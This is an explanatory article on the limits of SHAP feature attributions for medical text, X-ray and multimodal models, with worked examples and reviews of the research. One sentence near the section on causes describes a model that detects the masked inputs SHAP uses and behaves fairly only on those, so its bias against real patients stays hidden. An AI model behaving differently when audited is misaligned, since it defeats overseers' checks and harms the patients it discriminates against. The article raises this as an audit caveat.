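The 148-token review defends a Mel Brooks comedy despite its faults. The model's output is 3.63 in log-odds, or 97% positive, and the base value is −2.17, so the SHAP values must add up to 5.80. The plot divides the review into 25 visible pieces, which the table groups by their place in the argument.

| What the reviewer writes | Tokens | Total | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
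| The film is badly underrated | 13 | −0.70 | "easily the most" −0.357; two others |
| It has flaws and is unrealistic about homelessness | 43 | −1.31 | the admission −0.627; a long joke in brackets −0.167; the full stop −0.511 |
| Many jokes fail | 7 | −0.78 | one block |
| But it is lovable and impressive | 40 | +8.51 | "But" 2.49; "lovable" 2.385; "impressive" 2.222; "is" 1.676; "still," 1.319; "society" −0.958; nine others |
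| It is no masterpiece, but it isn't bad | 13 | +0.98 | one block |
| Brooks should have cast another lead | 32 | −0.90 | two blocks, −0.554 and −0.346 |

As on an image overlay, red marks text that raises the output and blue marks text that lowers it. The word "But" has the strongest highlight. It expresses no opinion of a film on its own, though here it follows a string of complaints and introduces praise, which probably explains its large value. The opening sentence is praise, yet all three of its pieces are blue. A full stop lowers the output three times as much as the 27-token joke before it. The colours show how the text affected the model's output, which can differ a good deal from what the words mean to a person.

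The fifth row is the clause "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either," which combines two negations and an insult into mild praise. The plot gives the whole clause a single value, 0.977, so it doesn't show how "not" and "crap" interact.

Clicking on this block brings up the label "0.977 / 13", where 0.977 is the block's total and 13 is its number of tokens, for an average of 0.075 per token. A reader might mistake 0.977 for the value of each token, but the 25 pieces add up to 5.80 only if the first number in each label is a total.

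The *force plot* above the text is a horizontal bar that lines up the pieces of text on a numerical scale. In this review, the red pieces push the output up from the base value by 12.15 and the blue ones push it down by 6.35, so the evidence against a positive verdict is much greater than a reader would guess from "97%". Pointing at a piece of text underlines its part of the bar. SHAP's developers describe the force plot as much more quantitative than the coloured words, and a clinician who sees only the words misses that information.

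In another of the four reviews, a highlight helps explain a likely error. The model gave the review a 1.6% probability of being positive, although the reviewer praised the film's tender side. The strongest highlight is the blue word "Stinks", at −2.169, which the reviewer used only in naming the film, *Life Stinks*. A reader who knows the title can see that the model probably treated the word as criticism. Clinical terms could mislead a model in a similar way. For example, "normal pressure hydrocephalus" is a disease, despite the word "normal".

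### When a report rules something out

Radiologists spend much of a report listing what they did not find. Suppose a report contains only the words "No pneumothorax", and a model estimates the probability that the report is abnormal. The table gives invented outputs for two models.

| Words visible | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "no" | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| "pneumothorax" | 0.95 | 0.70 |
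| both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In model 1, "pneumothorax" adds 0.45 if it enters first and subtracts 0.05 if it enters after "no". Its SHAP value is the average, 0.20. "No" subtracts 0.15 if it enters first and 0.65 if it enters after "pneumothorax", so its value is −0.40. The plot therefore shows "pneumothorax" in red, although the report rules it out. Model 1 handled the negation well, because "pneumothorax" slightly lowers the output once "no" is there, but a radiologist who sees the red word might conclude that the model missed the negation.

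Model 2 ignores the connection between the words. "Pneumothorax" always adds 0.20 and "no" always subtracts 0.40. Its SHAP values and colours are identical to model 1's. But model 2 would be dangerous with a report that says "no effusion" in one sentence and describes a pneumothorax in the next, because it would still subtract 0.40 for the "no".

The automatic merging wouldn't help here. In model 1 the joint effect of the two words is −0.50, so the plotting function would merge them only if their separate effects were below 0.005, and those effects are much larger. A developer could instead define "no pneumothorax" as one feature with a value of −0.20, and the whole phrase would be blue. That would remove the misleading red word but still wouldn't distinguish the two models.

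### Reports and X-rays explained separately

The same difficulty seems to appear in a system for real radiology reports. Zamir, Khan and colleagues describe it in *Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data* (JMIR Formative Research, 2025). They trained separate models to sort reports and images into normal and abnormal, using a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from Indiana University. After cleaning, they had 3,169 reports (634 for testing) and 6,471 images (1,294 for testing).

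The best of 24 text classifiers was a fine-tuned language model, LLaMA-3.1, with a reported accuracy of 98%. Logistic regression, a far simpler method, reached 94%, which suggests that the wording of these reports makes the task easy. The researchers acknowledge that templated reports may have inflated the accuracy. Their best image model, the convolutional network DenseNet169, reached 84%. Some of the published counts don't match other reported figures. The text model classified 614 of 634 reports correctly, which is 96.8% rather than 98%, and the counts for the image model add up to 1,494 films, 200 more than the test set contained.

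The paper shows LIME displays for reports and images, but SHAP displays only for reports. In a report that the model rated 76% likely to be abnormal, LIME marked "spine", "thoracic", "chest" and "degenerative" as the main evidence, though only "degenerative" describes a finding. In a report rated 96% normal, "acute" counted as evidence for normal, along with "normal" and "no". This makes sense if the report had a phrase like "no acute disease", but the word looks wrong by itself.

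One of the two SHAP plots shows "pneumothorax" and "effusion" in red, which marks words that push the prediction towards abnormal, and "lungs" and "heart" in blue. The paper's text calls the prediction abnormal, but the caption labels the report normal. If the caption is right, the red words may come from a sentence that ruled out both conditions. In the other plot, "abnormality" is red and "cardiopulmonary abnormality" is blue. It is unclear whether the models received the negations, because the researchers removed common words using a standard list that includes "no" and "not", yet "no" appears among LIME's highlighted words.

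The first plot's base value of −0.888 is the model's output before any words of the report are visible, so Zamir and colleagues are wrong to interpret it as a sign that the model was confident of an abnormal result. If the scale is log-odds for "abnormal", −0.888 corresponds to a probability of only 29%.

For the X-rays, LIME outlined influential superpixels in yellow and shaded areas red or green. The normal X-ray also had red areas, which a radiologist could easily take for suspected disease. The researchers did not test any of the displays with radiologists, and they describe the clinical usefulness as uncertain.

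### One model that reads both

If one model reads both a patient's X-ray and report, SHAP can divide the credit for a single prediction among image patches and text tokens, as it did in the pneumonia example with two lung regions and the word "fever". Two separate models can't show whether the X-ray or the report matters more, because each has its own output.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, turned such values into a percentage for each type of input. The text's share is

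$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{patches}} |\phi_j|}$$

and the image has the rest. In the pneumonia example, "fever" has a SHAP value of 0.117 and the lung regions have 0.417 and 0.167, so the text's share is 17% and the image's is 83%.

The vertical bars mean that minus signs are ignored, because Parcalabescu and Frank wanted to measure how much each type of input affected the prediction, in either direction. Ignoring the signs makes the percentages depend on how the developer divides the input. If smaller patches split the second lung region's 0.167 into 0.267 and −0.100, the sum is unchanged, but the image's share rises to 87%. To limit this problem, the researchers matched the number of patches to the length of the text, which gave most images 16 patches. They hid words with a mask token and patches by setting their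 pixels to zero.

MM-SHAP doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is right, so it can detect that a model uses the image even when the answer is wrong. A simpler test, removing the image and measuring how far accuracy falls, would miss this because accuracy can't fall when the answer is already wrong.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models on everyday photographs with captions or questions. When the models judged whether captions matched photographs, the text's share was about 50% for CLIP, 36% for LXMERT, and 57% to 64% for four versions of ALBEF. The shares varied between examples, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that a figure from one model or task holds for another.

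Clinical models may rely heavily on text. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025) introduces a test that swaps images or texts between patients with opposite diagnoses. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that swapping the text hurt performance far more than swapping the X-ray, in both general and medically adapted models. Swapping only the X-ray lowered the accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model, from 0.76 to just 0.72. These results are not Shapley values, but they suggest how a display could mislead clinicians. If software scales the colours of the X-ray and the text separately, the X-ray can look as vivid as the text even when it barely affected the answer.

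### When the output is free text

Shapley values divide up a number. A model that drafts a report produces sentences, so the developer has to choose a numerical score that changes when part of the input is removed.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores tokens by comparing the model's answers. It deletes some tokens from the prompt, has the model answer again, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. The similarity measure compares the words in the two answers and gives rarer words more weight. A token's importance is the average similarity in runs that include it minus the average in runs that don't.

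This gives every subset the same weight, so despite the name it isn't quite the Shapley formula. With the eight outputs of the pneumonia example, it would give 0.4125, 0.1625 and 0.1125, which are close to the SHAP values but add up to 0.6875 instead of 0.70.

The similarity score is a bigger problem for medicine, because a sentence that reverses a diagnosis can score higher than one that rewords it. "There is a pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75 if every word has equal weight. "There is a pneumothorax" and "The left lung has collapsed" share no words, so their similarity is 0.

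Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method by inserting random words into prompts. Real words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones on average. But random scores also produced a gap of 0.017, when they should have produced none, so the evidence for the method is weak.

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) applies the idea to images. PixelSHAP outlines the objects in a photograph, hides different combinations of them, and compares the model's answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings handle rewording better, but they may still give a sentence and its negation similar numbers.

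In tests on everyday photographs, PixelSHAP with its best general masking method ranked the relevant object first in 50% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for choosing the most central object. The answer key came from GPT-4o, which wrote the questions and picked the relevant objects. Masking an object along its exact outline worked less well, because the silhouette could reveal what the object was. A mask in the shape of a lung tumour could also reveal the tumour, and hazy pneumonia has no clear outline to mask.

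The other option is to keep the original answer and measure how its probability changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software hides part of the input, feeds the model its original answer one token at a time, and records the probability of each token. If the model wrote "small left effusion" and hiding the lower left lung halves the probability of "left", the log-probability of that word falls by 0.69. This score picks up a reversed diagnosis more directly, because "no" has its own probability. But it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial system provides.

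When a model generates text, SHAP can explain each output word separately. Its display shows the input beside the output, and pointing at an output word colours the input words that affected it. A radiologist who points at "effusion" in a drafted report and then at "left" might see quite different highlights.

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) summarises a whole answer by scaling the SHAP values for each output token to the same total size and then averaging them. As a result, "the" influences the summary as much as "effusion". In four models from 2023 and 2024, the text's share was between 85% and 97% for questions about everyday photographs. Part of this is unavoidable because a model needs to read the question to answer it. The image's share rose when the models explained their answers, so a written explanation may draw on the image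 more than the answer did.

A method that needs less computation treats the whole image as one player and the whole text as the other. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses it for general models. Suppose hiding the image lowers the answer's log-probability by 2, hiding the text lowers it by 5, and hiding both lowers it by 6. Revealing the image then raises the log-probability by 1 if the text is still hidden and by 2 if the text is already visible, so the image's Shapley value is the average, 1.5. The text's is 4.5, which makes the image's share of the total 25%. The researchers use this share to put the scores of individual patches and words on a common scale.

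Some recent work on medical models uses methods other than SHAP. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. The explanations of its answers, which its developers call exploratory, are based on gradients, attention weights and other internal signals.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes MedFocus, which blacks out one anatomical region, or a preset group such as both lungs, at a time. It adds up the drops in log-probability across the original answer and ignores any rises, so unlike SHAP it leaves out evidence against the answer.

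The researchers compared MedFocus with 11 existing methods on cases where they had good evidence of what the model used. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when they edited the finding out of the X-ray, and kept its answer when they edited the rest. They measured the overlap between each method's box and the radiologists' box as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. For yes/no answers on one dataset, MedFocus reached 54%, while the best existing method reached 39% by marking almost the entire film. On a dataset with much smaller findings, MedFocus reached only 15% and the best existing method 14%. None of the 11 methods used Shapley values, so the results don't show how well SHAP would have done.

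## What can a correct SHAP value not tell a clinician?

Sampling error, coarse blocks and shifting colour scales can distort a SHAP display, but more computing time and better design would reduce these problems. Others would remain even if the software calculated every SHAP value exactly, because they come from what a SHAP value measures.

### Either finding or both

Suppose a model checks a chest X-ray for a shadow in the left lung and a shadow in the right lung, then outputs 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. One version outputs 1 if it finds at least one shadow, and another outputs 1 only if it finds both.

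| Shadows present | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| left only | 1 | 0 |
| right only | 1 | 0 |
| left and right | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an "either" model outputs 1 if at least one of two shadows is present, and a "both" model outputs 1 only if both are. For a patient with both shadows, both models output 1. In the "either" model, the shadow that enters first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. In the "both" model, the first adds nothing and the other adds 1. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each shadow's value is 0.5 in both models, and the overlays look the same.

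Suppose the radiologist decides that the left shadow is only a skin fold. Without that shadow, the "either" model still outputs 1, while the "both" model drops to 0. A radiologist who took 0.5 to mean that half of the prediction depended on the left shadow would be wrong about both models.

The usual response is to calculate *interaction values* as well. For two features, the interaction value is the output with both, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "either" model and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the "both" model. A negative value means the findings are redundant, a positive value means they reinforce each other, and zero means their effects add up. Interaction values also distinguish the two models for "No pneumothorax" in the previous section, which had identical SHAP values. The interaction between the two words is −0.50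 in the model that accounts for the negation and 0 in the model that does not account for it.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, describe a software library that extends SHAP in this way. With more than two features, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present, so the library averages over all the possibilities:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\bigr]$$

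Here $T$ is any group of features that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, and the other symbols are as in the Shapley formula. In the pneumonia example with lung regions A and B and the word "fever", the interaction between A and B is 0.10 without "fever" and 0.15 with it, so the average is 0.125.

Adding these numbers to the ordinary SHAP values would count the joint effects twice. One of the library's methods, k-SII, avoids this. For pairs, it subtracts half of each interaction from the SHAP values of the two features involved. The rise of 0.70 in the pneumonia example then has six parts:

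| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Region A | 0.292 |
| Region B | 0.092 |
| "Fever" | 0.042 |
| A with B | 0.125 |
| A with "fever" | 0.125 |
| B with "fever" | 0.025 |

About 39% of the rise comes from pairs, which an ordinary overlay can't show. For the "either" model in the two-shadow example, the same method assigns 1 to each shadow and −1 to the pair. For the "both" model, it assigns 0 to each shadow and +1 to the pair.

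Including values for groups of blocks makes the explanation longer. An X-ray with 16 blocks has 120 pairs and 560 groups of three. The values are guaranteed to reproduce the model's output for every combination of blocks only if the software includes groups of every size, which takes 65,535 values. Muschalik and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. The library also offers other ways to divide the credit between single features and groups, so the developer must choose one.

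Interactions are hard to draw on a scan or a text, because a patch or a word has only one colour. The shapiq library can draw features as a network with interactions as links, but according to its source code, its sentence plot colours only the effects of single words. For the model that handles "No pneumothorax" correctly, k-SII gives −0.15 to "no", +0.45 to "pneumothorax" and −0.50 to the pair. The sentence plot would show "pneumothorax" in bright red and "no" in pale blue, and would leave out the −0.50 that makes the overall effect negative. This would be more misleading than ordinary SHAP highlighting, where "no" has the stronger colour.

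### Two meanings of "absent"

A SHAP value also depends on what replaces a hidden feature. *Marginal* masking takes the replacement from any other patient, while *conditional* masking takes it only from patients whose visible features match.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small model to show the difference. In clinical terms, suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient's temperature is above 38°C and 0 otherwise. The record also has a "fever" box for the nurse to tick, which the model ignores. The thermometer and the box always agree, and half of all patients have a fever. For a patient with a fever, the model's average outputs are as follows:

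| Visible | Marginal masking | Conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| temperature only | 1 | 1 |
| box only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal masking gives the temperature 0.5 and the box 0, while conditional masking gives each 0.25. The box gets half the credit because the tick is enough to work out the temperature, even though the model never uses the box. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object to methods that credit features a model doesn't use. A hospital checking whether a model used patients' ethnicity could get a false alarm from conditional masking if ethnicity was correlated with something else in the record.

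Marginal masking has a different weakness. It combines one patient's temperature with another patient's fever box, which produces records with a temperature of 39°C and no fever. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) criticises such inputs as highly unrealistic and illustrates them with handwritten digits spliced together from different images. The model was not trained on these combinations, so its output for them may be unrelated to how it handles real patients' records.

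Four simple models give the same output for every real patient, because the temperature and the box always agree.

| The model outputs 1 if there is | Marginal: temperature | Marginal: box | Conditional: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| a high temperature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a tick in the box | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a high temperature and a tick | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a high temperature or a tick | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

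The marginal values differ between the first two models only because those models give different outputs for records that never occur. The conditional values are the same for all four models, so a clinician can't use them to tell which feature a model reads.

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal masking. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Changing the temperature input doesn't change the box, so the box should keep its usual distribution across patients. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional masking but used marginal masking as an approximation because it was easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right method and that attempts to improve it made it worse.

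Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They used linear models and defined the correct credit as the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Marginal masking gives this result for any linear model, so the test was almost certain to favor it. It did come closer than conditional masking, both on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones.

The best argument for conditional masking is that it correctly answers questions about information, such as how much the model's expected output changes when a clinician learns that the box has a tick. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes estimating conditional SHAP values with either a generative model that learns which input values go together or a second model that learns the average outputs directly. Both methods add another trained model, which has its own errors.

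In medical images, filling masked regions with pixels from other patients' images is close to marginal masking, while inpainting is closer to conditional masking because the fill depends on the surrounding tissue.

### Common findings and retrained models

SHAP compares a patient with the average patient, which can surprise a reader even when the features are unrelated. Suppose a risk score gives one point for a cough and one point for coughing up blood. In the reference group, 90% of patients have a cough and 10% cough up blood. A patient with both scores 2, and the average score is 1. The cough gets a SHAP value of 0.1 and coughing up blood gets 0.9, although the model gives them equal weight.

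Sundararajan and Najmi regard this kind of result as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that it makes sense, because the rarer finding does more to explain why this patient differs from the average. Both views are reasonable, but a clinician who sees the two values could easily conclude that a cough barely affects the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi propose *Baseline Shapley*, which uses one fixed reference input. If the reference is a patient with no symptoms, each symptom gets a value of 1, but the developer then has to justify that reference. Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that the many versions of the Shapley value give such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning.

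Related features also cause trouble when a developer retrains a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if the features are collinear (carry overlapping information). In the fever example, one training run might produce a model that uses the temperature, and the next might produce an equally accurate model that uses the box. A faithful ranking has to put the temperature first for one model and the box first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking can avoid the conflict by leaving the two features unranked, but then it isn't complete. A computer proof checker has verified the theorem, but the theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises in hospitals. Clinicians should be careful about reading anything into a change of highlights after a software update.

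### Small changes to a finding

A correct SHAP value does not show how the predicted risk would change if a finding were slightly different, which clinicians often want to know. A positive value for a shadow, for example, does not guarantee that the risk would fall if the shadow were a little fainter, even though it seems to imply that.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail. The invented models below have one feature, the brightness of a patch of lung, which is 100 in the patient's film and 150 in the reference film.

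| Model | Output at 90 | Output at 100 (patient) | Output at 110 | Output at 150 (reference) | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

When a model has only one feature, the SHAP value is the model's output for the patient minus the reference output. The first three models have the same SHAP value, but as brightness increases around the patient's value, the first model's output rises, another's falls and the other's doesn't change. The fourth model has a SHAP value of zero, although it is just as sensitive to brightness as the first.

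The theorem generalises this example to every method that is *complete* (another word for efficient) and *linear*. Linearity here means that if a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's value depends only on its own effect. SHAP with marginal masking has both properties, as do integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional masking but did not prove one.

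Two more assumptions are needed. First, the feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range of interest, as 150 lies outside the range from 90 to 110 in the table. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

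Now imagine a reader who uses only the SHAP values to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rises with brightness" and "falls with brightness". The reader's *sensitivity* is the chance of correctly identifying the first behaviour, and the *specificity* is the chance of correctly identifying the second. Each is the worst result over all the models with that behaviour. The theorem states that

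$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin instead of reading the SHAP values gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which reaches this limit. No rule for reading SHAP values can guarantee a better result.

The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP values could still be informative about a particular model, or about most models that people train. The theorem also doesn't change what a SHAP value means. In the table, 0.20 is still the correct difference between the patient's output and the reference output.

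Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied less extreme cases. They proved that, for a family of simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution's sign disagrees with the curve's direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of small images. They then changed one feature at a time and tested whether the attributions predicted the model's response. SHAP and integrated gradients did little different from guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

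The image results don't transfer easily to radiology. The images showed digits, clothes and everyday objects, and the test changed single pixels, which a radiologist wouldn't ask about. An explanation might do better if the test changed a whole lesion.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival comparison. The theorem shows that this conclusion needs further evidence, because a feature with a Shapley value near zero can still have a real effect, as in the fourth model.

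Their remedy is to ask the model directly. If the question is whether a watermark affects the prediction, a developer can change the watermark many times and run the model each time. For one feature, the chance of detecting a real effect with $m$ random changes is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^m$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ is how far the feature may vary, and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $L$ = 1, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs grows very quickly if several features vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. At a hundredth of a second per run, this would take a little over three minutes, which is practical for an audit but slow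 for every patient in a busy clinic.

### Irrelevant findings with high scores

SHAP can also give credit to a finding that plays no part in the decision about this patient. Huang and Marques-Silva set out to compare the SHAP software with exact Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and found that the exact values also had problems.

The strict definition of relevance used here is based on groups of features. A group is *sufficient* if fixing its features at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient group is *irreducible* if every feature in it is necessary for that guarantee. A feature is *irrelevant* if it belongs to no irreducible sufficient group.

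One of their examples has three yes/no features. In clinical terms, suppose a model uses one blood marker for adults and a different one for children. For an adult whose adult marker is negative and whose child marker is positive, the model predicts no disease. Being an adult with a negative adult marker guarantees this prediction, so the child marker is irrelevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva treat all combinations of features as equally likely, which makes the base value 0.5. The Shapley formula gives −0.25 for being an adult, −0.375 for the adult marker and +0.125 for the child marker. The child marker's value is positive because it raises the average prediction by 0.25 whenever it is added before the patient's age group, which happens in half of the orders. A clinician would see the child marker highlighted in red even though the model doesn't use it for adults.

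The order of importance can also be wrong under this definition. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a model with two yes/no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.5 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

For a patient with both features, feature 1 alone guarantees the model's output of 1. But its SHAP value is zero, because SHAP averages the 0.25 it adds when it is included first with the 0.25 it subtracts when it is included second. Feature 2 has a SHAP value of 0.25, even though it is irrelevant to this patient's output once feature 1 is known.

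Other papers extend the result. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) presents a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with any number of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows such errors in more families of models.

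None of this shows how common the problem is in clinical models. The examples are small, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the frequency of such models to later research. Some combinations of features are also more common than others in real patients. If laboratories never ran the child marker on adults, the example above could not occur.

A more basic reply is that SHAP provides a different kind of explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient groups and treats the two as equally valid. Shapley values average a feature's importance over many variations of the input, while a sufficient group concerns one particular input. In the blood test example, a positive child marker raises the model's expected output if nobody knows the patient's age, so +0.125 is correct as an average. This seems right as a defence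 of the mathematics, but a clinician seeing an adult already knows the patient's age and is more likely to want an explanation specific to that patient's input.

Létoffé and colleagues want to keep the Shapley formula and change the payoff. In their strictest version, a group of features scores 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for being an adult, 0.5 for the adult marker and 0 for the child marker. They prove that with this payoff, a feature's value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

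The repair has drawbacks. The new values are never negative, so they can't show evidence against a prediction. A developer also has to decide how large a change in probability counts as a different prediction. Létoffé and colleagues show that the new values are hard to calculate even for some types of model where ordinary SHAP values are fast to calculate exactly. The repair also doesn't help with interactions. In the two-shadow example, each shadow still gets 0.5 in both models.

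They also tested sSHAP, a version that needs less computation. It runs the usual SHAP software on a new payoff, which is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and sSHAP for none. However, the trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so 43 out of 112 doesn't estimate how often SHAP fails in general. sSHAP also has no guarantee. For the blood test model, it would only reverse the signs, and the child marker would get −0.125 instead of zero.

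*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes more broadly that the game behind Shapley values doesn't match what people want to use the explanations for. It advises against using them outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

### The model and the disease

Even a SHAP value that perfectly described the model would not identify the cause of a disease. Suppose a model gives a chest drain on an X-ray a large positive value for pneumothorax. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a pneumothorax, so the drain is evidence that the patient has or had one, but it didn't cause the condition. In their defence of marginal masking, Janzing and colleagues likewise claim only that the inputs cause the model's output, and make no claim about causes outside the computer.

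A SHAP value is easier to mistake for a causal effect when the finding could plausibly be a cause. If a patient's low blood pressure has a SHAP value of 10 percentage points in a risk prediction, raising the blood pressure with a drug would probably lower the model's output, but it might not lower the patient's actual risk. Estimating the effect of a treatment requires a trial or a causal analysis of patient data.

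*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a partial solution. Its method lets a developer specify which features influence which others, and then includes the indirect effects in each feature's value. Suppose the model from the earlier example still reads only the temperature, but the nurse's box is replaced with an infection that always comes with a fever. If the developer specifies that the infection causes the fever, the infection and the temperature get 0.25 each, and all of the infection's value comes from its indirect effect. If the developer specifies that the fever causes the infection, the temperature gets 0.5 and the infection gets 0. The model and the data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from medical knowledge that the developer supplies. The values still describe effects on the prediction, not on the patient's health.

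These limits apply even when a model's developer is honest. A developer can also hide a bias by building a model that detects the unnatural inputs created by masking and behaves fairly only on those. The SHAP values then look harmless while the model still discriminates against real patients.

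## Do the highlights on medical data match what the model uses?

Suppose a model learned to detect pneumonia from two hospitals' X-rays. One hospital treats very sick patients, and its radiographers put a metal marker in the corner of every X-ray. The other treats mostly healthy people and uses no markers, so the model can do well by detecting the marker. It gives a new patient from the first hospital an 80% probability of pneumonia. If a developer hides the marker, the probability falls to 15%, but hiding the pneumonia only lowers it to 78%.

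An accurate explanation of this prediction would colour the marker and leave the lung almost blank. Whether that counts as a good explanation depends on the question:

- *Localisation* is how well the highlight covers the disease.
- *Faithfulness* is how well the highlight reflects what the model used.
- *Plausibility* is how convincing the highlight looks to a doctor.

| Overlay | Localisation | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
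|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the marker | poor | good | poor |
| Red on the pneumonia | good | poor | good |

Doctors may not keep these questions apart. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) observed that doctors tended to assume a heat map was completely faithful, and then accepted or rejected the model's suggestion based on how sensible the map looked. A doctor who did this with the pneumonia model would trust its prediction after seeing the wrong overlay and reject it after seeing the right one.

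Text models take shortcuts too. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero et al., 2026) used SHAP to examine a language model that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. The model misclassified a study of the safety of outpatient lung biopsies as cancer, and SHAP attributed the mistake mainly to the word "biopsy". If SHAP was right about the model, that highlight is useful because it reveals the shortcut, even though the word is poor evidence for cancer.

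### Overlap with expert outlines

Localisation is the easiest of the three to measure. An expert outlines the lesion, and the software highlights the pixels whose importance exceeds some threshold. The usual score, also used in the MedFocus tests, is *intersection over union*, which is the area shared by the outline and the highlight divided by the total area they cover. If a tumour covers 400 pixels, the highlight covers 600, and they share 300, the score is 300/700, or 43%.

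Two older benchmarks, neither of which included SHAP, made many researchers doubt the heat maps on chest X-rays. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods on X-rays showing pneumothorax or pneumonia. It checked how well the maps located the disease, whether they changed when the model's weights were randomised, and whether separately trained models produced similar maps. Every method failed at least one check, and networks trained specifically to locate the disease did so better than the maps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven matched the outlines less well than a separate group of radiologists did, especially on small findings and complicated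 shapes.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that overlap scores also assume models should rely on the same regions as people. Under that assumption, the overlay of the metal marker would score zero even though it correctly shows what the model used.

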